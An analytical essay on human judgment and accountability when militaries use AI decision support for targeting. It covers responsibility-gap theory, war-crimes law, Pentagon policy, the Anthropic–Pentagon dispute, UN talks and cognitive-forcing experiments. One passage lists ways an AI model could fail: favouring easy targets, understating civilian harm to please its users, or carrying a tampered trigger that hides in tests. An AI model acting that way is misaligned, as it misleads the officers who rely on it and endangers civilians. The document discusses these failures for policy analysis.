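In the Iran war, some staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence such as the record of the Minab school, but it gave them no advice about the record's age. The three experiments don't cover errors of omission like this one, because they tested only how people respond to advice they can see.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not show whether participants became less careful when the adviser gave no advice, because in those rounds participants gave one answer and moved on. To find out, researchers could ask two groups to review the same 40 target records, two of which are out of date. One group would work without help, and the other would use software that usually flags old records but misses those two. If the second group overlooked the two records more often, the difference would measure the errors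 of omission that the software caused. The researchers would also need to record who opened a newer picture, because failing to check is a different mistake from checking and misreading the picture.

People who resist a machine's recommendations won't necessarily do well on such a test. A cadet who sees that the wings don't match the AI's answer has a reason to look again, but an old record with no flag gives no such prompt. An officer who distrusts the software might check every record anyway. Another might reject any advice they disagree with, yet assume without thinking that the software would have flagged a problem.

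## Who is responsible when the decision is shared?

Suppose an officer assumes that the software would have flagged any problem and approves a strike that kills a farmer. His family will want to know who is to blame. The officer believed what was on her screen, the software's developer never saw the farm, and the commander who demanded more strikes didn't know about this one. Some philosophers argue that it may be unfair to blame anyone in such cases, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

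### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that if you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because you knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, an operator who knows from the manual what an ordinary machine will do can control it, and is therefore responsible for it. Matthias thinks this no longer holds when a machine learns, because nobody can predict everything it will do.

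Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Put together, the two arguments have five steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning system behaves in ways that its makers didn't write down and can't fully check.
3. Neither its makers nor its users could therefore have foreseen or prevented some of its mistakes.
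4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Some deaths therefore have nobody who can fairly answer for them.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He imagines an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it didn't choose these targets. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but can't fully answer for what they do. An army could still hold the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

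Sparrow's aircraft is very different from a lorry detector. Many detectors learn from pictures and then stop learning, so engineers can test the finished version before anyone uses it. Knowing the error rate is often enough to blame someone for the errors, though Matthias objects that tests yield only statistics and can't rule errors out. If a detector mistakes one farm lorry in ten for a launcher, a commander who uses it in a district with 200 farm lorries should expect about 20 false launchers. He knows that some farmers will be in danger but can't foresee which, just as an artillery officer can't foresee where a stray shell will land. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable.

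The third step is therefore convincing only when nobody could reasonably have known even the rate, perhaps because the detector was used on a kind of lorry that its testers had no reason to expect. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

### Does somebody answer for the machine anyway?

An autonomous weapon does not attack until somebody switches it on. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander remains in control because he could have left the weapon off. That may be enough control for him to be blamed, but blame also requires knowledge. If the developer told him that the weapon ignored farm vehicles, and he had no reason to doubt it, he did not know that it might attack one. He is to blame if he used the weapon without good reason when he knew, or could have found out, that it was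 unpredictable.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A victim's family would at least know whom to hold responsible, and a general who expects to lose her post over a mistake may test the software more thoroughly. But agreeing to take the punishment doesn't make someone guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence isn't guilty of his crime.

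Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. An advantage of this approach is that each person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. If two officers know that a lorry belongs to a farmer and both sign the order to destroy it, each is as guilty as if they had signed alone. But the approach doesn't help if everyone in the chain acted reasonably, because then there is no fault to share. Drinkall describes a related worry, that spreading agency across people and AI can obscure who was responsible. In that case somebody may be to blame, but investigators can't tell who.

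A state can also compensate a family when no individual was at fault. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents for which no one is to blame. Compensation meets a real need, but the family still doesn't learn who did wrong, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know.

These replies all seem easier to apply to decision support, because a person approved the strike. Sparrow expected human approval to avoid his dilemma for a while, but he thought a version of it would remain if people relied heavily on a machine's judgments. His example was a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons that a computer has classified as friend or foe. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 acted on such an icon. Matthias was more pessimistic about human supervision in general, because people can't check a machine that is too fast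 for them or has information they lack.

Whether the officer's ignorance excuses her depends on why she was ignorant. If she could have opened that morning's footage and didn't bother, she is at least partly to blame. If she had only a label to go on and thirty seconds to decide, much of the blame belongs to whoever gave her so little to work with. With decision support, somebody is usually to blame, but it may not be the person who approved the strike.

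### The moral crumple zone

People may still blame the person who approved the strike. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had only limited power to prevent the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation.

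One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled (its wings lost lift). The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

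Elish argues that the pilots shared control with the automation and its designers but bore a disproportionate share of the blame, though she doesn't claim that they did everything right. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. A military rule that a human always makes the final decision could have a similar effect, because investigators would know in advance whom to question first.

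If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the Army board treated the Patriot tactical director as a moral crumple zone when it recommended a reprimand. But Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and both the press and the investigators blamed its software. Elish thinks it mattered that investigators had worked on the case for months before the public heard of it. Her article covers a few accidents and the public's view of them, mainly in America, so it doesn't show how often operators take unfair blame or what courts decide. An officer under investigation may also blame the software to protect herself.

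The responsibility gap, which leaves nobody to blame, can lead to its opposite, the crumple zone, which puts too much blame on one person. If investigators can't work out who was at fault, the person whose name is in the log is the easiest to blame.

Operators may also feel less responsible when a machine narrows their choices. *Don't blame me* (2026) gave people overseeing an AI system a support tool that left them with six, four, two or just one option. Participants held the AI and its developer about as responsible when they had one option as when they had six. The study tested human oversight in general, so it is only weak evidence about officers who approve strikes.

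### What would a court have to prove?

To convict, a criminal court has to find that a particular person did something forbidden in a particular state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. An officer who honestly believes that a farm lorry is a rocket launcher doesn't intend to attack a civilian target, even if her mistake was careless.

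The hardest cases involve recklessness, which falls between intent and carelessness. A reckless person notices a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a careless person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. Judges have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had directed the siege of Sarajevo. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, read Article 30 as excluding it. American commanders have tended to define war crimes narrowly. After the strike on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and the head of Centcom said that the term "war crime" typically applied to intentional acts.

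Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander with effective control over forces is also criminally responsible for their crimes if he knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent. But someone under his command must first have committed a crime, and neither an officer who made an honest mistake nor a piece of software has done so.

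The duty to take precautions applies whether or not anyone can prove a crime. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and the attack must be canceled if it becomes clear that the target isn't. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

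A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and owes compensation if they break the laws of war. It can't escape this responsibility by blaming a machine that its forces chose to use. But it is liable only if a rule was broken. If its forces did everything feasible to check a lorry before attacking it and still killed a farmer, the state may not be liable.

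### Who would answer for the lorry?

Suppose the lorry at the barn was carrying irrigation pipe, and the strike killed the farmer and two of his workers. The developer had found that its software often mistook farm lorries for launchers at dusk, and had said so in the manual. An analyst who had read the manual passed on the recommendation, with its score of 85 per cent, without mentioning this problem. The officer approved it in thirty seconds without opening the morning's footage. Their commander had told staff to clear 100 targets a shift and had refused a request for more time to check them. No rockets had fallen that day, and the drone could have waited.

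The analyst was careless, and the army could discipline him for it. He committed no war crime if he just forgot about the weakness at dusk. If he knew that the lorry was a farmer's and hid this to get the man killed, he would be guilty of murder or a war crime, even though the officer who approved the strike was innocent. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through somebody else.

The officer's case depends on what she knew. She knew from the score that there might be a 15 per cent chance of hitting something other than a launcher, but taking a known risk isn't always reckless in war. If rockets had been about to hit the camp, taking that risk might have been justified. Here she could have spent ten minutes on the footage, and the delay would have done little harm. If she didn't know about the problem at dusk and trusted the analyst to mention it, she was probably only careless.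 If colleagues had warned her about it the week before, she may have been reckless, which would matter under the Galić ruling but probably not at the ICC.

The commander may deserve more blame than the analyst or the officer, but he would be hard to convict. If neither of them committed a crime, he can't be guilty under Article 28. A prosecutor could try to charge him with a crime of his own. Article 30 counts a result as intended if the person is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If the scores are accurate and his staff strike 100 lorries that each score 85 per cent, about 15 of the lorries will be harmless. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of making no mistakes is less than one in ten million. The commander could therefore be practically certain that his policy would kill people by mistake, whereas the officer took a risk with one lorry.

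That argument would probably fail, because courts usually judge attacks one at a time, and anyone who orders a long campaign knows that some strikes will go wrong. The argument is more convincing if the commander knew how high the error rate was and could easily have reduced it. He also can't fairly claim that a lack of time made checking infeasible, because he created the shortage himself without an urgent reason.

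The developer would probably face no criminal charge. To convict someone of assisting a crime, the ICC has to show that they acted for the purpose of making the crime easier. The family might sue, but American courts often protect military contractors that built what the government specified and warned it of dangers they knew about. The note in the manual would therefore strengthen the developer's defense, even though it didn't protect the farmer. If the company had hidden the test results, it would deserve much more blame and have a weaker legal position.

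The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Its forces probably failed to take feasible precautions, because they could have looked at the footage before they fired. The family's lawyers also wouldn't have to prove which of the state's people was most at fault. Compensation would be harder to get, since other countries' courts usually can't hear claims against a state over its military operations.

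The strike could leave three people dead and a state owing compensation, with nobody guilty of a war crime, because the law of war crimes mostly doesn't punish carelessness. The law would treat the people involved much the same if a tired scout had misidentified the lorry. The family might call this a responsibility gap, but Matthias and Sparrow's argument doesn't explain it, since several people could have prevented the strike and the developer had foreseen the mistake.

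### What the UN mission concluded about Minab

On 17 September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, created in 2022, published its findings on the strike on the Minab school and on another strike the same day in the city of Lamerd. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and video. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

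The mission found no evidence of any military use of the school, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it. It considered this worse than negligence, because the Americans were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The finding therefore depends on the Galić ruling's broader view of the mental element.

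According to *War likely to worsen repression in Iran*, the mission had used a different charge against Israel, finding that it had intentionally directed an attack against a civilian object when it struck Evin prison in June 2025. Choosing a charge with a less culpable state of mind for Minab makes sense if the Americans thought the school was a military building.

But the charge of indiscriminate attack is also difficult, because Additional Protocol I mainly uses that term for attacks that people don't or can't aim at a specific military objective, and the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact. Critics could say that aiming a precise missile at one building, in the belief that it was military, was a mistake and not an indiscriminate attack. The mission's defenders could answer that people who don't check what a building is haven't really aimed at a military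 objective. But this comes close to making every serious failure to verify a target a war crime, which many governments would reject. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning on war crimes, though it calls the report painstaking in its account of Iran's own abuses. The failure to take feasible precautions looks easier to establish, and it would be enough to make the United States responsible as a state.

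To convict an individual, a prosecutor would also have to show who was aware of the risk. If CNN's sources are right that senior officials ignored warnings about outdated intelligence, those officials may have been reckless. The person who approved the target may have heard none of the warnings and made an honest mistake.

The US government rejected the findings. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. Neither response, as reported, addressed how American staff had checked the school. In June, President Trump said that "nobody" attacked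 the school on purpose. Even if he is right, his statement doesn't answer a finding of recklessness. Centcom denies that American forces struck Lamerd. The newsletter writer Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

The mission's report isn't binding, though prosecutors could use its evidence. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court could normally take the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred it. The United States could veto a referral. American military courts could try American personnel without either step, but commanders would probably have to decide whether to hold a trial, and their own orders might be part of the case if the reports of ignored warnings are right.

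## What do law and policy require of the human?

Investigators and courts examine a strike after it has gone wrong. Governments can also set rules for what a person must know or do before anyone uses force. But most of the rules they have written or proposed apply to weapons, and few apply to an officer approving targets that software has picked.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central requirement, quoted by Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

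This wording is broad. It requires the weapon's design to make judgment possible, so an operator who has a working abort button but never looks at the screen hasn't breached it, though other parts of the directive require operators to take appropriate care. Judgment "over the use of force" can mean deciding to send a weapon into a valley or deciding to hit one lorry there. "Appropriate" sets no minimum. American diplomats explained in a 2018 working paper for UN talks that the word is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations.

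The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A captain may exercise enough judgment by switching on a ship's automatic guns.

The directive requires senior officials to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Among other things, the weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is internal policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

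The Pentagon may already have rewritten its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version was still in effect in May 2026, but NDTV reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, a period that ended in September. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed updating because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". New definitions could matter as much as a new central requirement, because they determine which weapons senior officials have to review.

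### When the software only recommends

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive misses much of the software that now shapes strikes. The directive covers weapons, and a program that ranks targets isn't a weapon, because nothing happens until a person acts on the ranking. Policymakers have assumed for the same reason that such software preserves human judgment, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that it has already narrowed the choice before the person sees anything.

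In one example, the software gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The target then prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options using only aircraft already nearby. The software proposes one with a larger blast and updates its estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes.

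All three are using judgment, but they are considering a number the software gave them, which may be as misleading as a count of working phones in Gaza.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list ways advanced AI models could fail unnoticed. A model might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. It might underestimate civilian harm because its users want to hear that a strike is possible. An enemy might have tampered with it so that it behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when it meets a certain trigger. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, which makes them plausible in a headquarters but doesn't show how often they would occur there.

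The law of war applies whatever software an army uses, even where the directive has a gap. Commanders must still take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the question in an inquiry into the Minab school strike would be whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. This is a sensible test, but it gives an officer little guidance in advance. According to Lyngaas, the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain armed forces can use AI.

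Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. The extended directive would require that one person be named as accountable for each engagement that relies on AI to suggest targets, and that operators carefully review each suggested target at every stage of the targeting cycle. Lawyers would have to review the software the way they review a new weapon.

Naming one person would help investigators, but it could also create a moral crumple zone if that person gets no more time or information than before. The reviews would also need staff. General Kurilla, who used to run Centcom, says the command's system could handle more than 1,000 targets a day. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets at each of the six steps would take 500 person-hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. A large command could find 42 people, but it would lose some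 of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

### More speed, with warnings

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April, the Pentagon says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't contain any.

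A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

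Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these problems are. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The office that helps teach the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, about one person for every 100 projects. The GAO's Alissa Czyz also pointed out that the principles are in a memo, not a formal instruction. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify who oversees AI and address the staff shortage.

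Witnesses from outside the Pentagon told a congressional hearing on 16 September that they doubted formal approval was enough, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI is worded differently but is similarly flexible. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepts that real-time supervision can be a harmful constraint, for example when a warship has to stop a very fast missile. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's newer targeting plans over human control and says the defence ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, a government can't easily find out whether its level of human involvement was appropriate.

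The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, committing to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. This commitment applies more directly to an officer reading a ranked list than the directive does, but the declaration is not legally binding.

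### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to limit how an army uses its software. Anthropic makes Claude, the language model that was used alongside Maven in the Iran war. In talks last winter, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. In February Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Hegseth's request to remove the limits, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude").

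Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argues that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier whose terms forbid work they need. He told CNBC that their other suppliers develop weapons, and that the whole supply chain is at risk if those companies can't use Claude to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

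They also describe the limits differently. Michael says that Anthropic's terms ban "battlefield management" and weapons development, which would cover much more than the two uses reported from the talks. A ban on battlefield management might stop Claude from helping to rank targets for an officer to approve, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow.

In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop military contractors from using Claude. The government normally applies this label to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

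On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the supply chain risk designations against Anthropic, finding that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her ruling allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

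On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. It also cited cases in which the model had reportedly refused government tasks. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals, but the majority thought the remaining evidence was enough. It held that the law doesn't require malicious intent and rejected the free speech claim that had succeeded in California.

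Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority read a law meant for hostile foreign companies so broadly that it could cover any contractor, and that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In early December the court had apparently not yet decided on the request, and the Washington designation was in force. Michael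 said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

Neither court had to decide whether a human must approve a strike. The disagreement that matters for human agency is over who sets the limits on the army's use of AI. A company's terms may constrain a general in wartime even though no voter or legislature chose them, and they stop applying when the army changes supplier. If the army may instead do anything lawful, the only limits are legal ones, and the law currently sets very few on where AI can be used in choosing targets.

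### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

States could set limits for one another and for every supplier. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group prepared a text for the parties to build on. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgment", the American term, with "control", the term treaty supporters preferred. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that in September 2026 the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian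 opposition had put even this limited agreement in doubt. The campaigner and journalist Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the group's report heavily watered down.

In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of them are outside the convention, which has only 128 parties. The committee decides by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the resolution doesn't oblige any state to negotiate.

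The convention's parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most delegations supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish in one year. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording weakened over the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 the parties had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

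The missing words matter because they would have committed the parties to negotiating bans. An "instrument" could be a treaty or a guide to good practice. The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international law and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

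The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing law of war is enough. American officials add that more precise weapons could spare civilians and that early bans might prevent this. Russia's delegation reportedly also said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Israel opposed binding rules too, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

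About 100 countries at the conference wanted a binding agreement. Supporters worry that armies will use the weapons widely before any rules exist. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could also reach armed groups and criminals.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. According to Anews, the ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that directly target people. The Red Cross argues that a user who doesn't know what a weapon will hit, or when and where, will struggle to protect civilians as the law already requires.

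The United States is right that the law of war applies without a new treaty. But states that agree an attacker must take feasible precautions can still disagree about what this means for a drone that searches for targets on its own for an hour, and a treaty could settle that. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, perhaps through the General Assembly. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, but the United States and Russia never joined it, and they could stay out of a new treaty too.

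### Two standards and one ranked list

Applying the rival phrases to one case helps show how they differ in substance. Suppose software ranks 40 targets, with the lorry at the barn in third place. An officer approves the first 20 in half an hour, or 90 seconds for each. She sees a picture, a score and an estimate of civilian harm, all from the same software. Ordinary guided missiles then hit the targets she approved.

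Under Directive 3000.09, the missiles must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They meet this requirement because each one goes where she sends it. The requirement does not cover the 90 seconds or the list.

The idea behind the American phrase is stricter than that. The 2018 working paper argued that "judgment" is a better word than "control" because an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if she only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommended. By that reasoning, the officer exercised little judgment if she approved the 20 targets by habit. But the directive applies the word "judgment" to the weapon's design, not to how she worked through the list.

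ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to preserve "meaningful human control", a standard that appears to require more. People must control the use of force in substance as well as in form, and she has no independent information and very little time, so on most readings she lacks meaningful control. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, someone else in the system could still have it.

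But the Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, and the officer's strikes fall outside that category because she approves them. A treaty limited to those weapons wouldn't apply to her list, even if states adopted "meaningful human control" in its strictest form.

| Rule or proposal | Does it reach the officer's list? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, only the weapons she uses | Inside the Pentagon, until it changes the policy |
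| Political Declaration | Yes, mainly through training | No |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No, if it covers only weapons that attack without approval | Undecided |
| Law of war | Yes, through the duty to take feasible precautions | Yes |

The new rules would therefore cover the officer who switches on an autonomous weapon for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea, but not the officer with the list, even though she may have decided less. An army could even exempt a drone from the rules by adding a button that somebody presses every five seconds.

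States could close the gap by treating an attack as autonomous when people passively approve a machine's recommendation, as Blanchard and Bruun's argument about de facto autonomous weapons implies. They would then need a way to recognise passive approval. Alternatively, they could write separate rules for software that proposes people or objects to attack. Those rules would have to exclude maps, weather forecasts and much of the other information that informs a strike. They would also be hard to enforce. An inspector can test whether a drone attacks without permission, but to judge an officer's approval, the inspector would need to know how long she looked at the recommendation and what other information she opened, and armies rarely share such records with outsiders.

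## What keeps human judgment effective in practice?

An army can record how long an officer looks at a target and what other information she opens, which an outside inspector may never learn, and it can change the way she works. There are many proposals for doing this, but most of the evidence about them comes from civilians reading X-rays or solving puzzles online. That evidence is a better guide to how people use machine advice in general than to how a headquarters would use it.

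### Judging before the machine does

The officer could watch the video of the barn and record what she thinks the lorry is before the software shows its label. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they interrupt a quick, habitual response and make the person think. This one helps meet the condition that her judgment affects the outcome, because she has to form a judgment before it can have any effect.

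*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI offered advice with an explanation, but got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

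When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice at once followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. Under the forcing designs, those figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People who had no AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, so forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Across all the questions, participants found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered the share of correct answers from about 72 per cent to 67, because it made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

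Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much each mistake matters. Forcing gained about 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, forcing is worthwhile only when more than about 21 per cent of the advice is wrong. If following wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting right advice, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. An army would have to measure these figures for itself, but forcing looks most useful where the software is fairly unreliable or a wrong strike would do great harm.

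Professionals may react differently from people recruited online. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's advice with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the advice at once agreed 71 per cent of the time, and those who answered first agreed 65 per cent. Those who answered first agreed less often both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they were no more accurate overall. Both groups averaged about three minutes per X-ray.

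The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice later revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Answering first protected their independence, but they made little use of the advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. A headquarters that asks for a first judgment therefore also needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending the case to a second analyst or ordering a new image.

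Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing designs tested reduced bias from AI recommendations. People may also resent the extra work. In the meal experiment, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add mental load and make people perform worse. An officer who finds it a nuisance to answer first may type "launcher" every time.

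No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of making people who approve strikes give their own answer before they see the software's advice. In the aircraft studies with cadets and civilians, everybody answered first, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. Unlike the people in those studies, officers in a targeting cell would know the software's assessment before they opened a file if they saw only cases it had flagged. To prevent this, the headquarters would have to mix in some places that the software had passed over.

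### A second source with a date on it

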